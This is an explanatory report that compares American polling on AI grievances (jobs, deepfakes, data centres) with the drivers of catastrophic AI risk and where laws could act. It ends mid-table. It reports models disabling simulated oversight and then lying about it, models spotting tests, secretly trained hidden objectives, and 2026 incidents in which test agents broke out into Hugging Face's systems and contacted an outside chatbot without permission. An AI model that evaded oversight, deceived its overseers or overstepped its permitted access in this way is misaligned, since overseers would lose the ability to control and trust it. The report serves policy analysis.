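# Public grievances about AI and the drivers of catastrophic risk: how far they match

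## What drives catastrophic AI risk, and where a law can act on it

AI raises two different kinds of worry. The first is about harms that people can already point to. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a news column from September 2026, listed these as lost jobs, deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people), power bills and data centres. The second is about catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that AI leads to mass death, a lasting loss of human control, or human extinction. This worry is mainly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which a small number of companies build. A law that responds to the first worry may also reduce catastrophic risk, depending on how a catastrophe would come about and the stage of a model's life at which the law applies.

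Definitions of catastrophe vary, which matters when comparing probabilities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey that ranks AI risks by the judgement of 272 experts, defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or damage of similar scale to things like democracy. A cyberattack that cost more than $100 billion would meet this definition even if nobody died, but it would not meet the narrower definition above.

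### Four routes

Misuse happens when someone who already wants to do harm uses a model that makes it easier. Biological weapons are the clearest example. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that over 100 experts helped produce, describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology lab protocols. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make a weapon. This evidence is limited, because fixing a protocol on paper is much easier than carrying it out, and some experts think that getting equipment and regulated materials and performing difficult procedures are still obstacles for novices. Early controlled studies found that AI gave little or no more help than an internet connection. A more recent study found that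 AI helped substantially, but it used harmless tasks as substitutes for the real ones.

Most cybercrime comes nowhere near causing mass death. To be catastrophic, a cyberattack would have to hit something like a power grid. Still, attacks have come to require less human labour. In November 2025 one developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops before December 2025, knew of no real attack that AI had carried out alone from start to finish, but events in July 2026 made that finding out of date.

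Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. It does not require a malicious person. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a severe and lasting loss of control: the systems are able to undermine control, they tend to do so, and people deploy them where they have the opportunity. Such a tendency could arise without anyone designing it, because training can give a system a goal its developers did not intend. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched its training but differed from what the researchers wanted, a mismatch known as misalignment. In other laboratory studies, models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated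 oversight and then made false statements about having done so. Models have also become better at distinguishing a test from real use, which makes a reassuring test result weaker evidence of safety.

AI that speeds up AI research is on the list because it would shorten the time available to find and fix the other problems, though it harms nobody directly. In a pilot study, researchers asked forecasters how likely it was that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among generalists with strong forecasting records. Both figures predate the models of 2026.

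Extreme concentration of power is the hardest route to define. Saeri and colleagues describe the general risk as power and resources gathering in the hands of those who own or have access to powerful AI, which would also cover ordinary inequality. Concentration of power becomes catastrophic in the narrow sense only if a small group gains control that everyone else can never take back, listed on the survey's severity scale as "authoritarian lock-in". This could happen through tampering, if someone inside a developer secretly trained a model to serve hidden aims and the model then spread into government and business. Researchers have trained simple hidden objectives into models, but whether anyone could do this in practice without being detected remains an open question.

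### What makes each route more likely

Compute, the computing power used to train and run models, contributes to all four routes. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 operations, a common legal threshold. Compute is the easiest driver for a government to see because it requires chips, buildings and electricity.

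Better algorithms are much harder to see. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that algorithmic improvements cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year. At that rate, matching a model that needs 10^26 operations today would take between a quarter and a thirty-sixth of that in two years, or roughly 2.5 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^24 operations. A law with a fixed threshold of 10^26 would still cover the newest frontier models, because those keep growing, but it would miss models that had matched today's frontier with less compute. This is a serious gap for misuse, since an attacker needs a model that is good enough, not the best one. Developers also now improve performance by letting a model compute for longer when it answers, which a threshold on training compute does not count.

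The other drivers matter more for particular routes to catastrophe. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. Poor security for weights therefore makes misuse possible even if the developer never decides to release them, because a thief can remove the safeguards and run the copy unmonitored. Saeri and colleagues point out that a developer pays the whole cost of better security while the benefit goes to society at large, so there is reason to expect developers to invest too little in it.

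Autonomy bears most directly on loss of control. An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to pursue a goal with little supervision. The longer it works alone, the fewer chances people have to step in. Between 2019 and 2025, the length of the software tasks that agents could complete doubled about every seven months.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. If AI speeds up AI research, most of that speedup will happen there. A group that wanted to use a powerful model for its own ends would also have access to it there first. Axios notes that the large laboratories work with models weeks before releasing them, and have early training data on later models months ahead. Outsiders know little about how companies use or safeguard such models.

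Competition strengthens all of these drivers. A company that delays a model for further testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, and governments worry similarly about falling behind rival countries.

### How much of this experts dispute

Bengio and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether losing control of AI could plausibly lead to human extinction. Those who find it implausible expect either that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. The two sides disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will use them. Experiments on present systems do little to settle these questions. Bengio and colleagues also concluded that the systems of 2025 lacked the abilities that a severe loss of control would require.

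The evidence for present harms is different because people have already been harmed. Saeri and colleagues, who also give much attention to catastrophe, say that privacy violations, discriminatory outputs and deepfake fraud already harm people daily. Someone can think legislators should deal with these harms first without having a view on extinction. A law that protects teenagers from fake nudes achieves its purpose even if it doesn't change any frontier model.

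There is also a reasonable case for waiting to regulate the larger risks, because early rules can entrench measures that do not work. But conclusive evidence may come only once the harm has occurred. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" and do not resolve it. Laws against known harms mostly avoid the dilemma, which is one legitimate reason legislators find them easier to write.

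### Where a law can take hold

A model goes through several stages between the purchase of chips and an injury to someone. The order is simplified, since developers move back and forth between training, testing and use, but it helps show where a law would act. The rules in the right-hand column are examples.

| Point in the chain | What happens there | A rule that would act there |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A developer obtains chips, electricity and data | A county stops issuing permits for data centres |
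| Training | Computers adjust the model's weights | Developers must keep models in training off the open internet |
| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff and software use the model | A developer must test a model for weapons knowledge before staff may use it |
| Release | Customers get access, or anyone can download the weights | A developer must publish its safety tests before launch |
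| Use | A deployer, such as a hospital or an employer, puts the model to work | A doctor must check every AI diagnosis |
| Output | The system produces text, an image or an action | A chatbot must tell users that it is not human |
| Harm to a person | Someone loses money, health, work or reputation | The victim of a fake nude can sue the person who posted it |

The complaints on Axios' list fall at the two ends of this chain. Power bills and data centres belong to inputs, while deepfakes and lost jobs belong to use, output and harm. The routes to catastrophe depend heavily on the stages in between. Loss of control, faster AI research and a seizure of power could all begin inside a company that had released nothing. Outsiders normally can't misuse a model until it is released, unless they steal its weights. Saeri and colleagues similarly argue that, for the gravest risks, action by deployers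 or users would come too late or be too small in scale.

The point in the chain where a law acts is good evidence of what it will affect, but not proof. Some useful rules act outside the chain. For example, a law could require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, which would obstruct a bioweapon regardless of which model its maker had consulted. A law that acts at one point in the chain can also affect earlier points. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which developers filtered training data to prevent models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats or the ability to generate child sexual abuse material. If a ban on an output cost a company enough, the company might therefore change how it trains its models.

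### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Agents in the test got out of their closed environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They were active there for about two and a half days. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *OpenAI met sous cloche ses IA les plus avancées* reports that nearly 700 agents were involved. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its side on 19 July, according to the dates in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. It published its findings on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Several models took part, and the main one was an internal research model running with reduced safeguards.

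A second event occurred earlier in a model's life, when an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot without permission on 20 September. The details come from a lawsuit that California's attorney general filed against OpenAI on 16 November, and no court has yet tested them. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents of lost control while telling investigators of more than 80, though the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. Techniques de l'Ingénieur reports that Anthropic also disclosed incidents in 2026 in which its models behaved unexpectedly, including some attempts to break into other organisations'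 sites.

The July incident can reasonably be read as a security failure with modest damage. OpenAI described the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of models trying to solve the test. Hugging Face reported that the agents had reached five customer datasets, all apparently connected with such tests, and it found no effect on other customers' models or data. But Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a summit in November that significant losses of control were already happening, and that the next could come in financial markets. These views differ partly because "loss of control" has more than one definition. A United Nations scientific panel uses the term for any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, which plausibly includes the July incident. The incident does not meet the stricter definition in Bengio and colleagues,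 which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

On either reading, a duty that began at release would not yet have applied to the research model in July or to the model in training in September. The restrictions that followed were voluntary. OpenAI suspended its most advanced training for 11 days, until 1 October, and about three weeks later announced that the responsible course was to train frontier models without internet access, using a stored copy of web content instead. Anthropic doubts that this will work well because it considers complex web research hard to simulate offline. Meanwhile, members of Congress called for new rules.

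### Five questions to put to a law

Whether a law touches the drivers of catastrophe comes down to five questions.

1. Whom does it bind: the developer that trains the model, the deployer, the user, or someone else, such as a utility?
2. What triggers the duty? It might be an amount of compute, a test result, a launch, a complaint or an injury.
3. At which point in the chain does it act?
4. What is the sanction?
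5. Would the most capable model have been built or used differently because of it?

The fifth question matters most for catastrophic risk and is the hardest to answer, because it concerns a model that nobody built. Reasonable evidence would be a training run that a developer cancelled or isolated, or a model that it kept from its own staff until the model passed a test, but not a new label on a chatbot.

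California's lawsuit would bind the developer, and it reaches conduct during testing and training, which most rules about products do not. But it relies on general law, public nuisance and unfair competition, so it depends on an alleged wrong that has already occurred. The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation it proves. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, though a court might count differently. Penalties on that scale would not alter what OpenAI builds, because the computing for a single frontier training run costs around $500 million. The state has also asked for an injunction, which could alter what OpenAI builds if it dictated how the company isolates its models during training.

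## What people object to about AI in polls and protests

Surveys consistently find that many Americans are uneasy about AI, but they differ on what troubles people most. Every year since 2021, the Pew Research Center (2026) has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 52% of the 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally. In 2021, 37% were more concerned.

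Nearly all of that rise happened between 2022 and 2023, and the national figure has hardly changed since. But among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% in 2023 to 47%.

Another series does show attitudes becoming more negative across the whole population. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults between 19 and 23 March, found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. Much of the increase may come from people who were undecided the year before, because the share with no opinion fell by seven points and the share who expected more good fell by only four.

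Americans seem more worried about AI than most. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, compared the United States with 24 other countries and found less concern in many of them. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) cites Stanford data showing that the share of people worldwide who expect AI to do more good than harm rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. Only 34% of Quinnipiac's American respondents expected more good than harm. The comparison is loose because Quinnipiac asked about people's own daily lives, but the gap is large and the two trends run in opposite directions. Most of the detailed evidence about particular complaints is American, and people elsewhere may not give the same answers.

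### The main complaints

The polls agree most closely about jobs. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% thought AI was likely to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% eleven months earlier. McClain and Park report that 71% expect fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* describes a Bentley University and Gallup survey in which nearly eight in ten expected fewer jobs within a decade. The questions differ in wording and time period, so the similar answers are good evidence that the belief is widespread.

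Far fewer people expect to lose their own job. Among the 800 employed people in Quinnipiac's sample, 30% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier, and 48% were not concerned at all. Most respondents, then, are predicting job losses across the country rather than describing something AI has already done to them. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, who imagines self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 at all hours. People also object to what AI might do to the jobs that remain. In the Quinnipiac poll, 80% of respondents would be unwilling to work under an AI program that assigned their tasks and schedules.

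In the same poll, respondents were almost as pessimistic about education as about jobs, with 64% saying they thought AI would do more harm than good there, up from 54%. But they split almost evenly on health care, with 45% expecting more harm and 43% more good.

A related worry is that people will come to depend on AI. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports a poll that ABC, the Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos published in October. In it, 62% of people saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, as did 67% of those under 50. Younger people tend to know the technology better, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain their answers. McClain and Park note that most adults under 30 use chatbots, and that they are as likely to think chatbots hurt their creativity as help it.

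Democrats and Republicans differ more over economic inequality than over the other complaints. In the ABC poll, 66% of Democrats saw a high risk that AI would increase it, compared with 36% of Republicans and 54% of respondents overall. Income made little difference, which suggests that the answers reflect people's general politics at least as much as their own finances.

Fake content is different because many people have already come across it. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports a poll of 1,004 registered voters taken between 28 February and 2 March 2026. In it, 80% were extremely or very concerned that AI is eroding trust in what people see and hear in the news and on social media, and nearly nine in ten wanted clear labels on AI-made content. In Quinnipiac's poll, 28% said they had shared a video and later found out that AI had generated it. The true share must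 be higher, since some people never find out. These figures don't measure how many people have been the subject of a deepfake, which is rarer and usually much worse than sharing one.

People also object to data centres, the buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI models. Quinnipiac found in March that 65% of adults opposed building one in their community and 24% supported it. In late September, Quinnipiac asked 1,202 adults and found 72% opposed and 21% in support, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). In March, Quinnipiac also asked opponents whether each of three listed reasons was part of their thinking. Electricity costs were a reason for 72% of them, water use for 64% and noise for 41%.

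All three of those reasons are about the building, and the list gave people no way to say that they opposed a data centre because they disliked AI. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a campaign group called the Alliance for Secure AI, thinks that data centres stand for a wider fear of being replaced by AI and losing one's livelihood, as well as for rising energy prices. He has an interest in reading the results this way, but Quinnipiac's question can't show that he is wrong. If opponents mainly mind the bills, a rule that made data centres pay for their own electricity might satisfy them without changing the AI models inside, but it would not be enough if they mind the technology. Environmental worry is growing too, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026), which reports a September poll by the Associated Press, the research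 organisation NORC and the University of Chicago's energy institute.

### Why the top worry changes from poll to poll

Americans' main fear about AI appears to be unemployment, fakes or hackers, depending on the survey. Much of the difference comes from how the pollster asked.

In June 2026, Narrative Strategies, a communications firm, gave 1,033 registered voters a list of concerns about AI and told them to select every one that applied. The most common choice combined misinformation, scams and fake content, so people worried about fraudulent phone calls and people worried about political propaganda would both have selected it. Broader items like this tend to be selected more often. Privacy came next at 50%, followed by jobs at 48% and young people using AI in unsafe or unhealthy ways at 46%, though these three are so close that their order doesn't mean much.

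The ABC poll had people rate each risk separately, and hacking ranked highest, with 73% seeing a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. The five risks that ABC News reports do not include fake content or privacy. The ratings also measure how likely people think each risk is, not how much they mind it. Someone might think hacking more likely than mass unemployment and still worry more about unemployment.

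Few people mention anything specific about AI when a poll gives them no list to choose from. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* describes what voters said about AI in their own words. Most gave a general reaction, such as calling it helpful, a bad idea or dangerous. Only 5% mentioned threats to jobs, and 1% mentioned stopping data centres.

| Poll | Form of the question | Most common answer | Share pointing to job loss |
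|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | A separate question on each area of life | Fewer job opportunities (70%) | 70% |
| Narrative Strategies, June 2026 | Tick every concern that applies | Misinformation, scams or fake content (59%) | 48% |
| ABC News, October 2026 | Rate each risk | Hacking of secure systems (73%) | 65% |
| Fox News | Describe AI in your own words | "Innovative or helpful" and "a bad idea" (14% each) | 5% |

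Differences in how the question was asked could explain the range from 5% to 70% for jobs without anybody having changed their mind. A list reminds people of worries they hold but would not have thought to mention, and it may also prompt them to endorse worries they had never had. An open question can miss worries because it picks up what comes to mind first. The one used here asked about AI in general, so a person who was quite worried about work might just have answered "dangerous". It seems safest to say that jobs and fake content are near the top whenever a pollster offers them, and that no poll here establishes which is first.

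The hacking result also calls for some caution because the ABC poll came three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The news may have led more people to give that answer, but without an earlier poll that used the same question, we can't tell how many. Hacking is the everyday worry in these polls that is closest to a route to catastrophe, but the question covered everything from a stolen bank password to an attack on a power grid.

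### How much AI matters to voters

Respondents can easily agree that AI is worrying. Salience, meaning how important people consider an issue compared with others, is a stricter test of concern, and it better predicts whether a politician will feel any pressure.

AI was a middling voting issue in 2026. AP-NORC surveyed 1,119 adults between 8 and 12 October and found that 85% counted the economy among the most important issues in their vote, according to EconoTimes. The figures were 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care, 64% for the war with Iran and 35% for AI. Respondents could evidently choose several issues, since the five figures add up to 337%, so having to choose between issues doesn't explain AI's low score. AP-NORC found that 64% think AI is developing too fast, Scripps News reports. Many people must therefore hold that view without counting AI among the most important issues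 in their vote.

The November exit polls look rather different. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that 23% of voters in NBC's exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, a total of 56%. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) similarly found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most crucial issue.

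These results conflict less than they appear to. A voter can call data centres a major factor and say the same about prices, health care and the war. NBC also asked people who had just voted about data centres, after a campaign in which candidates talked about them constantly, while AP-NORC asked all adults about AI. The figures for stronger answers are much closer together. Gallup found in October that 30% of registered voters considered data-centre construction extremely important to their vote, according to EconoTimes, not far from NBC's 23% for "crucial". About a quarter to a third of voters seem to care a great deal. That is a large group for an issue that barely existed a few years ago, but the 56% figure on its own overstates its size.

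It is harder to say whether this concern changed anyone's vote. CBS News reports that most people who opposed a local data centre voted for Democrats, but most Republicans opposed one too, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long controlled. In Texas, though, the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had already promised to stop issuing permits for data centres, which his Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called a pause "in name only". Voters may not have believed him, or they may have voted mainly on other issues. President Trump's approval rating was 32% in one September poll, so Republicans would probably have lost seats even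 if data centres had not been an issue.

The parties nevertheless behaved as if the issue mattered. Nazzaro and Frazin report that the committee that works to elect Republican senators warned earlier in the year that data centres were an "anchor" around the neck of Jon Husted, who went on to lose his Ohio seat. This belief may influence legislation as much as the issue's actual effect on votes does, because politicians write laws in response to what they think voters will punish.

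### Who acts, and about what

Action is the hardest of the three measures, and people act much less than their answers to pollsters suggest. Use of AI has grown along with the worry, so the backlash is not a consumer boycott. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Quinnipiac's respondents who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who said they had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%. Some people may have little choice, though, if an employer or a school expects them to use it.

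Local campaigns against data centres have had the clearest results of any form of AI protest. Axios cites figures from Heatmap Pro, a data service, showing a record number of data-centre cancellations in the first quarter of 2026 amid local resistance. Developers also abandon projects because they can't get power or finance, so local opposition may not explain every cancellation. Even so, analysts at the investment bank Morgan Stanley described public pushback as an emerging "binding constraint", particularly on data centres.

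People who are angry about several things might end up at a planning meeting because a data centre needs approval, often from a local official who will stand for election again. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor at Quinnipiac, said, "AI faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address." A resident who thinks AI will ruin her children's schooling has no comparable place to object to the training of a model. But such a campaign has limited reach, since a county that refuses a building still has no say over the models that a company trains elsewhere.

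Students have protested more informally. In spring 2026, a graduation audience in Florida booed Gloria Caulfield, a property executive, when she called AI the next Industrial Revolution. Axios connects the incident to a Gallup survey in which only 18% of people aged 14 to 29 felt hopeful about AI. This is a single incident, but it is consistent with Pew's finding that worry has grown fastest among young people.

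Creative workers had more specific demands and could take them to their employers. Hollywood's writers struck for nearly five months in 2023, partly over how studios could use AI to write scripts. Actors struck the same year, partly over digital copies of their faces and voices. Both unions won contract terms on AI, which bind the studios that use the models but not the companies that train them. Parents who blame a chatbot for a child's death have mostly turned to courts and legislators, and they want safer products for minors.

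PauseAI and similar groups hold small marches to demand a halt to the training of more powerful models, mainly because they fear a catastrophe. Of the protesters described here, they are the only ones whose central demand would directly stop a company from building a frontier model. The others might slow a company down if their protests stopped enough data centres from being built, but that is not usually what they are asking for.

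## Whether the public underrates catastrophic risk

Marches against frontier AI are small, and far more people turn out to oppose a data centre. This doesn't settle whether the public underrates catastrophic risk, because "underrating" a risk can mean at least three things. People might think the risk less probable than it is, give too little weight to how bad the outcome would be, or get both of those right and still place the risk too low among the things they want a government to deal with. Someone can make any one of these mistakes without the others, and the evidence about each is different.

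### Likelihood and expected harm

Pollsters often ask people to rate how likely each of several risks is. The risk rated least likely isn't necessarily the one people should care about least, because a rare event can have a greater expected harm than a common one. Expected harm, the usual way to combine likelihood and severity, is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. The figures below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

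| Event in the next 20 years | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted cyberattacks disrupt hospitals | 70% | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Someone uses AI to make and release a pathogen | 10% | 10 million | 1 million |
| AI causes human extinction | 1% | 8 billion | 80 million |

Extinction is by far the least likely of these events, but it accounts for almost all of the expected deaths. It would still rank first by that measure unless its probability fell below about 1 in 8,000.

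Nobody can measure the probability of an event that has never happened, and if the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, so is the expected harm. The calculation also doesn't show what a government should do first, which depends on how much a law could reduce each risk and at what cost. If no available law could change the 1%, work on the pathogen would save more lives. Still, someone can rate extinction as the least likely risk and worry about it most without being inconsistent.

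### The polls of autumn 2026

Several pollsters asked about extinction or survival within a few weeks of each other. In a Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September, 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026). Politico summarised the results as 63% saying AI "could destroy humanity one day" (quoted in Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*). That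 summary is fair, but it groups people who are nearly certain of disaster with people who see a moderate risk.

Extinction looks much less prominent in ABC's October poll. Only 33% saw a high risk of it, the lowest share for any of the five risks ABC News reports. Democrats (40%) were more likely to see a high risk than independents (34%) or Republicans (24%).

Other polls show a similar difference between the parties. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a survey for the Economist between 18 and 21 September. That question covered AI's risks in general, not catastrophe specifically. Politico's poll showed a smaller gap on destruction itself, with 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters seeing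 at least a moderate risk.

In two of the polls, Americans worried more about misuse of AI than about loss of control. Given a choice, 52% of Quinnipiac's respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September, found that most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others.

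Large majorities want development to be slower or more careful. When Quinnipiac University gave people four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% chose stopping development of powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down. In the same poll, 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, completed on 20 September, in which 55% thought a slowdown would be good and 13% thought it would be bad.

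In an AP-NORC poll in October, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting the workforce, so the poll doesn't show which they would pick if they had to choose.

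Support for stopping AI altogether is weaker. CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop it completely, because most thought the United States had to develop it to compete, and faster than China. The 30% in Quinnipiac's poll chose a halt to powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, which is narrower than giving up AI. When Politico asked about pausing the development of more advanced models, 48% were in favour, 31% were against and 22% were unsure.

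### What changed after 2023

These fears predate the incidents of 2026. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would end the human race, and 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%. When YouGov repeated the question that November, the total was 43%. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* describes a survey of 1,110 adults between 27 November and 3 December 2024 in which 36% were very or somewhat concerned about the same outcome.

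Concern had risen again by September 2026, but unevenly. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share worried rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals, but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Unless moderates were less worried than either group, the national figure must have been above 44%, well above the 2024 low.

The summer's agent incidents and the warnings that followed from inside the industry may not fully explain the rise among liberals. Reuters/Ipsos found that 69% of Americans had followed the news that large AI companies were calling for a slowdown. But the incidents were equally public for conservatives, whose answers hardly differ from those of 2023. President Trump had meanwhile called warnings about AI a hoax. Party loyalty may therefore explain part of the rise among liberals, who had reason to take the opposite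 side, and part of the lack of one among conservatives. Some of the increase may also have happened before July, since the 2024 survey and the latest one are almost two years apart.

Broader attitudes changed little over the summer. In September, 53% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good, compared with 55% in March. Reuters/Ipsos found that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, but a difference that small could be due to chance in samples of this size.

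Public support for slower AI development also predates the incidents. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports a 2023 poll of 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, in which 72% wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) describes a 2025 survey in which 77% preferred that companies get AI right even if progress was slower. The two questions differ too much to show a trend, but a majority already held this view in 2023, three years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, when no such event was in the news.

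### How the public compares with experts

The public does not seem to underrate the probability of catastrophe. Its estimates appear to be higher than those of people who study it, though the available figures allow only a rough comparison.

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). The gap between the two indicates that a minority gave very high probabilities.

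Politico's respondents answered in words, so converting their answers to probabilities involves guesswork. If "almost certainly" means at least 90%, the 17% who chose it would bring the public's average to about 15% even if everyone else thought the risk was zero. If those who said "significant" meant 30%, the average would rise to about 21%, which is above the researchers' mean even before counting anyone who said "moderate".

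There are two reasons not to rely heavily on this. A researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 5% might well call that "significant", so the public and the researchers could agree more than their answers suggest. The two press accounts also word the top answer differently. The Blaze reports that 17% believe AI *will* almost certainly destroy humanity, whereas Landymore reports that they are almost certain it *could*, which a person can believe without expecting it to happen.

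Other expert estimates vary enormously, mostly because they concern different outcomes. The 272 experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed in late 2025 put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5%, assuming no new efforts to reduce it, but a catastrophe in that survey could mean $100 billion in losses. Forecasting tournaments that counted only much deadlier events, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for the same date. Forecasters in one tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. One could cite the tournaments to argue that the public exaggerates the risk, or the 21.5% to argue that it underrates it, but only the tournaments and the AI Impacts survey concern anything close to extinction.

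The AI Impacts survey is also three years old, and researchers may have become more worried since. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that there was a more than 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within the next decade, though he is only one person at one company. Kestin and Soares point out that researchers could be biased in either direction, because they understand the technical problems better than most people but have chosen to make a career of the technology. Nobody knows the true probability, so even a large gap between the public and the experts wouldn't show which was wrong.

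The public and the experts roughly agree that misuse of AI is a greater worry than loss of control. Saeri and colleagues' panel put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 at 21% for weapons and cyberattacks and about 17% for misaligned AI.

Fear of extinction also doesn't seem to come from unfamiliarity with AI. In 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. In the late-2024 survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% of the public as a whole.

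People may miss where the risk starts. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans scenarios in which an imaginary chatbot went wrong. The 24 scenarios, based on real incidents, covered 12 kinds of failure. People were widely aware of failures they could see in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures that came from earlier choices about design and release, such as how a developer had collected its data. The scenarios involved everyday mistakes, so the study doesn't directly show that people miss the sources of catastrophic risk in the same way. But weak security for model weights and the use of unreleased models inside a company are even harder for outsiders to see than data collection. A person could give extinction a high probability and still not think to ask for a rule about either.

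### What closed questions can inflate

Nearly all the figures so far come from closed questions, which offer a fixed set of answers, and the wording of these questions makes a large difference. In a late 2025 survey by Yahoo and YouGov, reported by Android Central, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. A few months later, a poll for the magazine The Argument found that only 27% of registered voters said extinction from AI was likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

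| Poll | Answer counted | Share |
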